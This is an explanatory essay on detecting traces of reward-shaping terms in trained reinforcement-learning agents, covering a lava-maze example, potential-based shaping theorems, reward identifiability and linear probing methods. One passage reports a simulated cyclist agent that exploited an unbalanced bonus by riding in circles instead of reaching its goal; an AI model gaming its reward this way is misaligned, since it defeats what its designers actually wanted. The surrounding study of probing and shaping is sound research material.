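# Probing trained agents for traces of reward shaping

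## Reward shaping, trained agents and linear probes

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a formula written by its designer gives each step a score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. When the event that matters is rare, such as reaching the far end of a maze, an untrained agent can wander for a long time with no reward to learn from. Designers therefore often add bonuses and penalties, called shaping terms, that give feedback along the way. This practice is called reward shaping. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, describes shaping as adding prior knowledge about what good states look like.

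Most agents today are neural networks, and the network usually doesn't receive the reward as an input, though designs that feed the previous reward back in are an exception. The reward acts during training by changing the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into actions. Can someone who has only the finished network recover the shaping terms from the numbers it computes as it runs? This matters in practice because some proposals for restricted AI systems depend on what a system can absorb about its makers from training alone. A shaping term is a convenient test case because it is a small, exactly specified piece of what a maker knew or wanted.

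### A maze with lava

One invented example will run through everything that follows. An agent moves through a grid, one square per step. Walls block it, stepping into lava ends the attempt, and reaching the exit ends it successfully. Each attempt is an episode. The layout changes from one episode to the next, though in most layouts the exit lies near the lower right-hand corner. The network's input is a picture of the squares around the agent, so neighbouring lava is always in view and the exit usually is not. The designer's formula has four parts:

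| Term | Amount | Variable behind it | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit reward | +1 at the exit | Whether the agent is at the exit | The task |
| Step charge | −0.01 per step | None; it is constant | A wish: time is costly |
| Lava charge | −0.05 for each step that ends next to lava | Whether lava touches the agent's square | A belief about what is dangerous |
| Distance bonus | +0.02 for a step nearer the exit, −0.02 for a step away | Walking distance to the exit | Knowledge of where the exit is |

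Similar mazes are standard in research, and many belong to Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) describes one Minigrid task with a sparse reward and a step penalty, and another in which each river of deadly lava has a single safe crossing point. The lava task in *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) gives a reward for reaching the goal equal to the episode's time limit, a penalty of the same size for hitting lava, and a penalty of 1 for every other step. Those experiments do not use Minigrid's default reward because it depends on the history of the episode, which cannot be determined from the current state. If a shaping term also depends on history, the network may be unable to track the variable behind it.

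Only the exit reward is clearly part of the task; the step penalty may or may not be. If the maze stands for a warehouse and the agent for a robot with a small battery, time is part of what the designer wants. If the designer added the penalty only to stop the agent from dithering early in training, it is a teaching aid. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want as a means to something else. They note that hand-written reward functions commonly mix the two because rewarding the means speeds up learning. In their opening example, a woman chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and care about her health, and her choice alone doesn't show which. Similarly, a −0.05 in a reward formula doesn't show whether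 the designer cares about time or only wanted to help the agent learn, so sorting the maze terms into task and designer's knowledge requires facts about the designer that the formula leaves out.

The knowledge can also come from a model. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a person supplies only a short description of the goal, and the shaping draws on a vision-language model, a network that handles images together with text. Anything a probe recovered from an agent trained this way might reflect that model's outputs more than any person's judgement.

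### From reward to weights

At each time step t the environment is in a state s_t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the designer's formula yields a reward r_t. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π(a|s): the probability of action a in state s. What training tries to increase is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

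The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. So discounting favours short routes even without the maze's step penalty, which strengthens that preference.

The lava charge and the distance bonus have different effects. Suppose γ = 1 and the exit is 12 steps away. The direct route takes 12 steps, three of which end next to lava, while a detour that stays clear of lava takes 16. The direct route earns 1 − 0.12 − 0.15 + 0.24 = 0.97 and the detour earns 1 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 1.08, so the detour is better. Without the lava charge, the direct route would be better, at 1.12 against 1.08, so the charge changes the optimal behaviour. The distance bonus doesn't affect the choice, because steps towards the exit and steps away from it cancel and both routes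 collect 0.24. Here the bonus is a case of potential-based shaping, which leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. It can still change how quickly the agent finds an optimal policy, but it is less clear what, if anything, it leaves behind in a trained agent.

The value function V_π(s) is the average return from state s when the agent follows policy π. Many training methods estimate it with a second network, or a second part of the same network. The part that chooses actions is the actor. The part that estimates value is the critic, and its estimates serve as a yardstick: after each step, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic had predicted. In the basic version that Murphy sets out, the comparison is

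δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

If δ_t is positive, the step went better than the critic expected, and the algorithm makes the action more likely in that state. If δ_t is negative, it makes the action less likely. Up to a weighting for discounting, the change to the actor's weights θ is

θ ← θ + η δ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

where η is a small step size and the last factor is the direction in weight space that makes action a_t more probable. The algorithm also nudges the critic so that its next prediction for s_t lies closer to r_t + γV(s_{t+1}).

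In these formulas the reward appears only inside δ_t, and the policy π_θ(a_t|s_t) takes only the state as input. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that a step in the maze brings the agent nearer the exit but leaves it beside lava. If the critic's estimate is 0.80 on both squares, the reward is −0.01 − 0.05 + 0.02 = −0.04, so δ = −0.04 + 0.792 − 0.80 = −0.048, and the step becomes less likely. Without the lava penalty, δ would be +0.002 and the step would become slightly more likely. The designer's penalty for lava thus affects the agent by changing the sign of δ. Training repeats such adjustments a very large number of times across different mazes, and the agent retains only their accumulated effect after the reward formula is removed.

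The critic is usually unnecessary after training, but training it may have changed the actor. Murphy notes that designers commonly use a single network with two outputs, one for actions and one for value, and train it on one combined loss, the quantity that training reduces. Training then adjusts the shared layers partly to reduce the critic's errors, and the critic has to predict totals that include every bonus and penalty. Murphy also reports an argument for using separate networks, because the actor and critic need different kinds of features. Whether the two share layers therefore matters to anyone looking for shaping terms in an actor.

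In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward in policy-gradient training "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". It strengthens tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations, but the agent doesn't have to represent reward, let alone pursue it. Training that selects for reward equally selects for whatever goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, an agent selected for reward is also selected for reaching red objects. Turner allows that reward can become an agent's target in some cases, and how often it would in very capable systems is open to dispute. This section relies only on the weaker claim that training with reward need not produce a representation of reward. In the maze agent, the first thing to look for is therefore a variable such as "there is lava next to me". A representation of "minus 0.05" would be a further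 and more surprising discovery.

### Activations and linear probes

A neural network processes its input in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. For each picture of the maze, one layer of the agent might produce 256 of them. Individual activations may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

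A linear probe is the simplest common tool for this. It is a small linear model that predicts some chosen variable from the activations of one layer. For a yes-or-no variable such as "next to lava", the probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights (one for each activation), b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For a quantity such as distance to the exit, a linear regression does the same job. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who introduced the name, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take measurements without influencing what they measure. They fitted theirs to the image categories that the network was learning, but pointed out that the labels could equally be something else. The approach has older relatives in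 neuroscience. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, researchers apply linear pattern classifiers to brain scans to decode what information the brain represents at a given time.

To train a lava probe, a researcher first runs the finished agent through many mazes and records its activations at every step. These recorded runs are called rollouts. The simulator stores the true position of everything in the maze, so a few lines of code can label each recorded state "next to lava" or "not next to lava". The researcher then freezes the network's weights and fits only w and b. This fitting problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so the fit cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on episodes that were not used in the fitting. Setting aside whole episodes is safer than setting aside random steps, because consecutive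 steps in one maze look almost alike, and a probe could score well on the test steps by memorising their neighbours.

The choice of rollouts matters because a well-trained agent may hardly ever stand next to lava, which leaves little data for fitting a probe. The benchmark in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) probes networks for facts such as the positions of objects in video games. Its data comes from either an agent that acts at random or a trained agent that takes a random action a fifth of the time. Both methods include states that a competent player would avoid.

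The label can also be the reward itself. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) fitted probes to predict whether a reward occurs in a given state of an Atari game. They used 100,000 frames, four fifths for fitting and one fifth for evaluation. Their networks had learned from recorded play without rewards, and they wanted to find out which would make good starting points for training an agent. The same procedure can be applied to trained agents, but a good score would mean something different there, because the networks in these experiments had never been trained on reward.

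The probe is restricted to a linear model because a linear model has little capacity to work out a variable itself, so it measures whether the network has put the variable into a form that is easy to use. A sufficiently powerful probe would do at least as well on the raw picture as on any later layer, because information in the strict mathematical sense cannot increase from one layer to the next. Alain and Bengio illustrate why form matters with a photograph of a lion and the same photograph printed as raw computer code. Only the photograph would let a person recognise the lion in time to run away.

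Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give a reason to expect such easy forms in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Parts of a transformer exchange information through linear maps, and they prove that any feature a linear map reads must occupy the same directions in the activations whatever the context. The theorem covers only features that a linear map reads. When they gave a small transformer a nonlinear output stage and trained it on modular division, it reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 per cent. A typical maze agent ends in a linear map from its last hidden layer to its action scores, so linear probes have a fair chance of working on that layer. In earlier layers, a failed probe is weaker evidence that the variable is absent, since the network may hold it in a form that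 no linear probe can read.

Accuracy is the share of test states that the probe labels correctly. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always giving the more common label. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random state next to lava than to a random state away from it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the agent stands next to lava in one state out of ten, a probe that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 90 per cent and an AUC of 0.5. Even a probe that beats both figures may not have detected anything the agent learned in training, because neighbouring lava is visible in the input, and the same kind of probe fitted to the raw picture might score just as well.

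## What counts as a trace of a shaping term

A trace of a shaping term is a difference in a network's activations or weights that the term caused. If a probe detects neighbouring lava more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw picture, the network represents that lava in a form that is easier to read than the input, but the lava penalty may not be the reason. Lava ends episodes, so an agent trained on the exit reward alone would also benefit from tracking it. To find a trace, a researcher needs to compare the shaped agent with a matched unshaped agent, which is trained identically except that its reward formula lacks the term.

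This definition doesn't specify what the difference is. The −0.05 in the maze formula involves a fact about the maze, a sum that builds up over an episode, a judgement of how bad lava is compared with other things, and a designer's decision. A network could encode some of these without the others, and showing that it encodes each one takes different evidence.

### Variable, forecast, weight and origin

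The easiest trace to look for is the variable that the shaping term is computed from. For the lava penalty, this is whether lava touches the agent's square; for a graded version, it would be the distance to the nearest lava. The variable counts as a trace if a probe in new mazes predicts it better from the shaped agent's activations than from either the raw input or the matched unshaped agent's activations. The first comparison shows that the network has made the variable more accessible, and the second shows that the penalty contributed to this.

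A network may also encode a forecast, the expected future sum of the term. If F_t is what the term pays at step t, the forecast in state s is

V_F(s) = E[F_t + γF_{t+1} + γ²F_{t+2} + … | s_t = s]

where the average is over what happens when the agent follows its own policy. With γ = 1, the forecast for the lava charge is −0.05 times the number of lava-side steps the agent can still expect to take. Imagine an agent on open floor, about to enter a passage where it will take six steps beside lava. The variable is "no lava here", while the forecast is −0.30. A researcher can label recorded states with the forecast by letting the agent run on from each of them and adding up the charges. Long routes tend to pass more of everything, so the useful test compares states that have the same lava reading now and the same number of steps left. If a probe still predicts the coming charges among those states,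 the network encodes more than the variable and the length of the route.

Neither result would show whether the agent treats lava as bad, or how bad. The signs of a probe's coefficients don't show this either, because they depend on how the researcher labels the squares. Coding lava squares as 0 and the rest as 1, instead of the reverse, gives the same probe with its signs flipped. Evidence about the shaping term's sign and weight has to come from the agent's behaviour. The reward function subtracts 0.01 for each step and a further 0.05 for a step beside lava, so with γ = 1 an agent that maximises its return should walk four extra steps to avoid one lava-side step, but should refuse to walk six. (Two routes between the same squares of a grid always differ by an even number of steps.) If an agent's choices switch between four and six, its lava penalty is between four and six times its step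 penalty. Choices reveal only this ratio, because multiplying every reward term by ten would not change them. To show that the preference depends on a pattern of activations, the researcher has to intervene on the activations, for example by shifting them along the probe's "lava" direction and seeing whether the agent turns away.

The remaining target is the term's origin, the fact that a designer added it to a task. One designer might penalise heat near the lava as part of the task, because the heat damages the robot. Another might add the same penalty as a teaching aid. In both cases the training algorithm receives only the total reward at each step, and the totals are equal. With the same random seed and deterministic arithmetic, the two runs end in identical weights, so no probe, intervention or behavioural test on the network could tell them apart. Evidence of origin would have to reach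 the network some other way, such as through text about its own training. Some training methods do keep the task's reward and the added reward separate. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that estimates a separate value for each. This might lead a network to treat the two differently, but it still wouldn't tell the network who added the second reward or why.

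### Three routes into the weights

Since the reward is not an input, a shaping term can leave a trace only by changing how training adjusts the weights. It can do so through the actor's updates, the critic's updates to any layers the two share, and the states the agent visits.

The actor's updates depend on how actions compare. Let Q_π(s,a) be the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. The advantage of the action is

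A_π(s,a) = Q_π(s,a) − V_π(s)

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that the δ_t in the actor's update estimates this advantage, without bias if the critic's values are exact. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone that relays network traffic would get a return of 4.0 by staying where it is. The baseline in that state is 4.2, so the advantage is −0.2 and training makes staying less likely even though its return is positive.

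A shaping term therefore affects the actor by this route only to the extent that it distinguishes between actions available in the same state. Suppose lava lines both sides of a passage. Stepping forward and stepping back incur the same lava penalty, so it cancels when the two actions are compared. They differ only in what comes later, because one direction leads out of the passage sooner.

The critic's updates involve no such comparison. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor–critic algorithm, trains its critic by squared error. An appendix to *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026), a paper on fair division, writes the loss as

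L(θ) = ½ E[(V_θ(s_t) − R̂_t)²]

where R̂_t is an estimate of the return and θ stands for the parameters of actor and critic together. The gradient is the average of (V_θ(s_t) − R̂_t)∇_θV_θ(s_t), and it changes every weight on which the value output depends. Any layers shared with the actor therefore come under pressure to encode whatever helps to predict the return. In the lava-lined passage, that includes how much of the passage is left, even where the answer has no bearing on which way to go. Using separate networks closes this route.

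Even then, a term can change what the agent does while it is learning, and so which states it learns from. A distance bonus that draws an untrained agent towards the lower right gives it early experience of exits but little of dead ends in the upper left. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, treat this guidance of early exploration as the purpose of potential-based shaping. They also show that the same shaping term can lead to very different training histories, depending on the agent's initial action values. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from the top left to the bottom right, using a shaping term derived from the optimal value function, the best state-based guidance possible. When its initial values were all −1 or all 1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With initial values of 0,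 it improved fast but took far longer to settle, and raising them to 0.01 fixed the delay.

The states an agent visits also affect the measurement. Allchin (2026) notes in *When Does Reward Teach State?* that results from a probe fitted to an agent's own rollouts reflect both how well the network tracks the state and how far the agent keeps to a few easily recognised states. A shaped agent that avoids lava and an unshaped one that moves along its edge would give their probes different data. To compare them fairly, a researcher would also record both networks' activations on the same set of states.

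### Shaping that leaves the optimal policies unchanged

For one family of terms, a theorem gives the effect on values and advantages exactly. It comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, and the shaping term pays the discounted change in that number:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that a policy is optimal for the shaped reward r + F if and only if it is optimal for r alone. γ must be the task's own discount factor, and Φ must stay fixed during training. In a task that never ends, Φ must also be bounded for the argument below to hold. In an episodic task, Φ must be zero wherever an episode ends. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this last condition was added after the original theorem. Ng, Harada and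 Russell also proved a converse, that a transition bonus of any other form may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment.

The proof is short. Add up the shaping rewards from step t to the end of the episode at step N:

[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] + γ[γΦ(s_{t+2}) − Φ(s_{t+1})] + … = γ^{N−t}Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_t)

Each potential between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ(s_N) = 0, the sum is −Φ(s_t), whatever the agent does after step t. The average return after any action in state s therefore shifts by the same amount:

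Q′_π(s,a) = Q_π(s,a) − Φ(s)

V′_π(s) = V_π(s) − Φ(s)

A′_π(s,a) = Q′_π(s,a) − V′_π(s) = A_π(s,a)

The primes mark the shaped task. These identities hold for every policy, and Klassen (2016), in lecture slides named after the paper, concludes from this that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

The forecast for a potential-based term is therefore always −Φ(s). With γ = 1, the maze's distance bonus corresponds to Φ = −0.02 × (distance to the exit), so its forecast is 0.02 × (distance to the exit). A linear probe for the forecast would be the distance probe with its coefficients rescaled, so no result could show that the network encodes one and not the other. The lava charge does allow such a distinction, as with the agent about to enter the passage.

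### A corridor with four cells

A corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, shows where a potential-based term ends up. The agent steps left or right, and a step left from cell 0 leaves it in place. Entering cell 3 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential Φ is 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0 for the four cells. The potential of cell 3 must be 0 because the episode ends there. The values below are for the optimal policy, which always steps right.

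| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential Φ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Unshaped reward for a step right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped reward for a step right | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| Unshaped value V | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Shaped value V′ | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Q(right) − Q(left), unshaped | 0.081 | 0.171 | 0.19 |
| Q′(right) − Q′(left), shaped | 0.081 | 0.171 | 0.19 |

In cell 1 without shaping, a step right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a step left is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. With shaping, a step right is worth 0.24 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 and a step left is worth −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.429. In both cases, the step right is worth 0.171 more.

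The critic's values rise towards the exit without shaping and fall towards it with shaping. Subtracting the shaped critic's values from the unshaped critic's gives 0, 0.3 and 0.6, which is the designer's potential. This is a very clear trace, but recovering it requires both critics, or independent knowledge of the unshaped values. The optimal actor need not change. If the designer discards the critic after training, and it shared no layers with the actor, the only exact record of the potential is lost.

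If a designer knows the task perfectly and sets Φ equal to the optimal values, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, every step right earns a shaped reward of exactly zero and every shaped value is zero. Schulman and colleagues and Klassen both note this for the general case. The critic then has nothing to represent, even though it had the best possible guidance. A measure that looked only for potential-like structure inside the shaped critic would score the designer's contribution as zero, while a comparison with an unshaped critic would recover it in full.

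### Terms that do change the optimal policy

Breaking the condition on endings can change which action is best. If the corridor's designer had given cell 3 a potential of 0.9, the gap in cell 1 would have grown from 0.171 to 0.31, and the best action would have stayed the same only because there is a single exit. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the exit with no original reward has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99.

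The maze's distance bonus fails the same condition. An agent that starts 12 steps from the exit collects 0.24 if it reaches the exit, but 0.18 if it dies in lava 3 steps away from it. Exact invariance requires a total of 0.24 at every ending, so the fatal step would have to give another 0.06. Müller and Kudenko add that cutting an episode off at a time limit also counts as an ending. The bonus also fits the discounting slightly imperfectly. If γ is 0.99, a step nearer and a step back earn 0.02 − 0.0198 = 0.0002, while a step away and a step back earn −0.0002. A potential-based term gives the same amount, (γ² − 1)Φ(s), for both round trips from a square s, so no potential reproduces the bonus exactly. The step charge is much larger than this difference here, but the theorem still covers the obvious formula for a distance bonus only approximately, and small differences in the actor's preferences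 could come from the mismatch.

Learned potentials need similar care. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) examines a method that turns any advice into a potential while the agent trains. In one test task, the exit was at the lower right of a grid and the advice rewarded every step right or down. The paper shows that bad advice could leave the agent with a suboptimal policy, and it identifies a flaw in the inventors' proof that the method leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the potential starts at zero.

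The lava penalty is far from potential-based. With γ = 1, the changes in any potential sum to zero around a closed loop, but stepping back and forth between two squares beside lava reduces the reward by 0.10 each time. Bonuses can also fail to cancel around a loop, leaving a net gain. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

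In mazes where the charge makes a detour the better route, an actor optimal for the shaped reward must behave differently from one optimal for the task. Where the shortest route passes no lava, the optimal route is the same with or without the charge. Forbes and colleagues state the general condition for a term to leave optimal behavior unchanged, which is that in every state the same actions must attain the highest long-run value before and after the term is added. They prove that in any non-trivial environment some terms meet this condition without being potential-based. Whether an optimal actor will show a term therefore depends on the mazes and not only on the term's form.

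### Which rewards lead to the same behaviour

The reverse question is how much of the reward one could work out from the exact behaviour it produced in an agent. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) answer this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* for several objects that can be computed from a reward function. For each object, they describe the complete set of changes to the reward that leave the object unchanged. The reward is partially identifiable when this set contains more than the trivial change.

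The table of action values, Q, is the most informative of the objects considered here. It determines the reward of every possible transition, except that reward can be shifted between the possible outcomes of one action without changing Q. In a deterministic maze each action has only one outcome, so Q determines every reward, and a person who knew the task's own reward could subtract it to get the shaping terms.

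A soft-optimal policy retains less. One version, the Boltzmann-rational policy, picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βA(s,a)), where A is the optimal advantage and β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. With β = 10, the gap of 0.171 in cell 1 of the corridor makes a step right about 5.5 times as likely as a step left. The probabilities depend only on advantages, so potential-based shaping does not change them. Skalse and colleagues show that, for a known β, the only other information lost is the shuffling between outcomes.

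The set of optimal policies shows only which actions are best, so it determines far less about the reward. The same policies stay optimal if one chooses any new value function, sets the rewards so that the best actions achieve exactly that value, and lets every other action fall short by any amount. In the corridor, "always step right" is optimal whether the exit gives a reward of 1, a reward of 100, or no reward while every step gives −1.

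For the two shaping terms in the maze, and for someone who already knows the task's own reward, this comes to the following:

| What is known exactly | Distance bonus, in potential-based form | Lava charge |
|---|---|---|
| Action values Q | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Soft-optimal policy, with β known | Not recoverable | Recoverable, up to an added potential-based term |
| Optimal policies | Not recoverable | Only within limits, from layouts where it could change the best route |

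The limits in the last cell come from the switch point, which lies between four and six extra steps. Recorded episodes give less information than a full policy because they don't constrain the reward on transitions the agent can never reach. For example, a penalty for standing beside lava would not show in the behaviour of an agent whose mazes had no lava.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself, so no behavioural test can recover a potential-based bonus from an agent that is exactly soft-optimal. The result does not extend to probes, because a network's activations are not a function of its policy. Two networks can give every action the same probability in every state and still compute those probabilities differently. Any trace of a potential-based term in such an agent would have to lie in how the network computes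 its choices. The theory neither guarantees nor rules out such a trace.

### What finite training can leave behind

Real agents stop training well before the point that these theorems describe. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what shaping does before that point. The paper compares two agents that learn a table of action values by Q-learning, which moves Q(s,a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′,·) after each step. One agent starts from a table Q₀ and receives the potential-based term. The other starts from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping. Wiewiora proves that, given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts at every update.

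The proof is by induction. Suppose the changes have been equal so far. The shaped agent's error contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because its reward does. The other agent's error contains the same quantity because its stored values include Φ(s′) and Φ(s). The errors are therefore equal, and so are the next changes. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that depends only on differences between action values gives the same choices with either table. Wiewiora notes that almost all the usual rules work this way, including greedy and softmax choice.

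On this account a potential is a set of initial guesses, and it affects behaviour most before experience has corrected them. Suppose that in the corridor all action values start at zero, α is 0.5, and the agent tries each action once in cell 1 before it has ever found the exit. Without shaping, both errors are zero and the agent learns nothing. With shaping, the value of a step right becomes 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 and that of a step left 0.5 × −0.3 = −0.15, so the agent now prefers to step right only because of the potential. If training stopped here, or if the agent rarely returned to this cell, the preference would remain in the finished agent as a trace that the theorem about optimal policies doesn't rule out.

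Actor–critic methods have a counterpart to this. An appendix to *PROMPTMINER* (2025), a paper on recovering the prompts behind AI-generated images, shows that PPO's estimated advantages stay identical sample by sample if the shaped critic equals the unshaped critic minus Φ. One line of algebra confirms it for a single step:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

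At the start of training, however, the critic has not yet learned this offset. If it outputs zero everywhere, a step from cell 1 to cell 2 has a δ of 0 without shaping and 0.24 with it, so the shaped actor shifts towards moving right until the critic learns the offset.

How far such errors reach the actor depends on a setting called λ in the method of Schulman and colleagues, which estimates the advantage as

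Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, and the advantage estimate is the observed return minus V(s_t). A potential-based term then changes the estimate only by an amount that depends on the current state. This affects the noise in the updates but not their average direction. With λ below 1, an inaccurate critic biases the updates, and that bias depends on the potential until the critic has learned it. So two laboratories could add the same bonus to the same task and leave different traces because they chose different values of λ.

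The critic may never fully adjust to the potential if it lacks the capacity to represent it. *SUAF* (2026) analyses a method that uses the immediate reward exactly and approximates the future part of the advantage from a limited number of features. In this method, a potential leaves the true advantages unchanged but can raise or lower the error of the approximated ones. Neural networks add a further complication because an update for one state changes the output for many others. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that Wiewiora's equivalence applies to them, and notes that the theorems on optimal policies do not describe how a learner behaves in finite time.

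Müller and Kudenko add the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to every reward except on the last step of an episode. The change gives no new information about which states are better than others, and the optimal policy stays the same. It can still make shaping more effective, both in small grids and in neural-network agents that balance a pole or drive a car up a hill. Agents trained with and without the constant could well end up with different activations. It would be correct to attribute that difference to the shaping term, even though the difference would carry no additional knowledge of the task.

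Some methods remove the added signal before training ends. The replacement that Behboudian and colleagues propose for the flawed method pushes the agent towards the advice at first, then fades the push to zero. The last part of training has no shaping, so any trace left in the weights comes from earlier in training. Whether such traces survive in a neural network has to be tested by experiment. There is some evidence that potential-based terms can affect what an agent represents. When Allchin derived a potential from perfect play on two small memory tasks, probes for the tasks' hidden state reached accuracies 30 and 35 percentage points above the majority-class baseline, about as high as after training on that state directly.

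## What a successful probe does and does not show

The accuracies that Allchin reports show that a linear probe can predict a hidden state from an agent's activations. It would be easy to read more into them: that the network worked out the state for itself, or that the agent chooses its actions by it. Those are stronger claims, and each needs its own test. For neighbouring lava in the maze, the tests look like this:

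| Claim | Test | Result in the maze that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe fitted on some episodes beats simple baselines on others | The probe recognises lava-side squares in new mazes |
| Computed or kept by the network | The activations let a probe predict the variable better than the current input does, and better than an untrained network does | The probe beats one fitted to the picture |
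| Used by the agent | Editing the activations along the probe's direction changes actions more than a random edit of the same size | Adding "lava" on open floor makes the agent turn away |

Attributing any of this to the lava charge still takes a matched unshaped agent.

### Testing on new data

Success on held-out episodes is stronger evidence the more those episodes differ from the ones used to fit the probe. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The probes predicted whether and how soon an attempt would succeed. On one benchmark, the best probe's R², the share of variation it explained, averaged 0.87 on new attempts at familiar tasks and −0.85 on unfamiliar tasks. A negative R² means that always guessing the average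 would have done better.

Testing on held-out episodes also can't expose a shortcut that works in all of them. Since the maze's exit usually lies near the lower right-hand corner, a probe for distance to the exit could succeed by tracking the agent's own position. Researchers can check for this by changing only the probed variable, for instance by moving the exit. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, ran such a test on π0.5, one of the robot policies that Zhang and colleagues had probed. Their linear probe for the fraction of a task still to go reached an R² of 0.95. They then swapped the object named in the instruction, so that "put the pear onto the plate" became "put the apple onto the plate", and the probe's output hardly changed. It had probably relied on the images alone. A probe fitted at a later layer, with swapped instructions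 among its examples, did respond to the swap, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the original probe's kind of success weak decodability, and reserve strong decodability for probes that also pass the swap test.

Allchin builds the majority-class baseline into the score itself, so that 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

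If nine states in ten are away from lava, a probe with 96 per cent accuracy has a recovery of 0.6.

A probe can also beat the majority baseline by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They probed the activations of ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech, using a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these tags are random, a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

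| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on real tags, but the large nonlinear probe could have reached its score largely by memorising, and shrinking it barely reduced its accuracy. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers, because a craftsperson's results depend on skill as well as materials.

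In the maze, the counterpart of a word could be the arrangement of floor, wall and lava on the eight squares around the agent. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 such arrangements. Each would get a random "yes" or "no" label and keep it in every maze, with "yes" as common as adjacent lava. A probe that predicted these labels nearly as well as it predicted adjacent lava would be a poor instrument.

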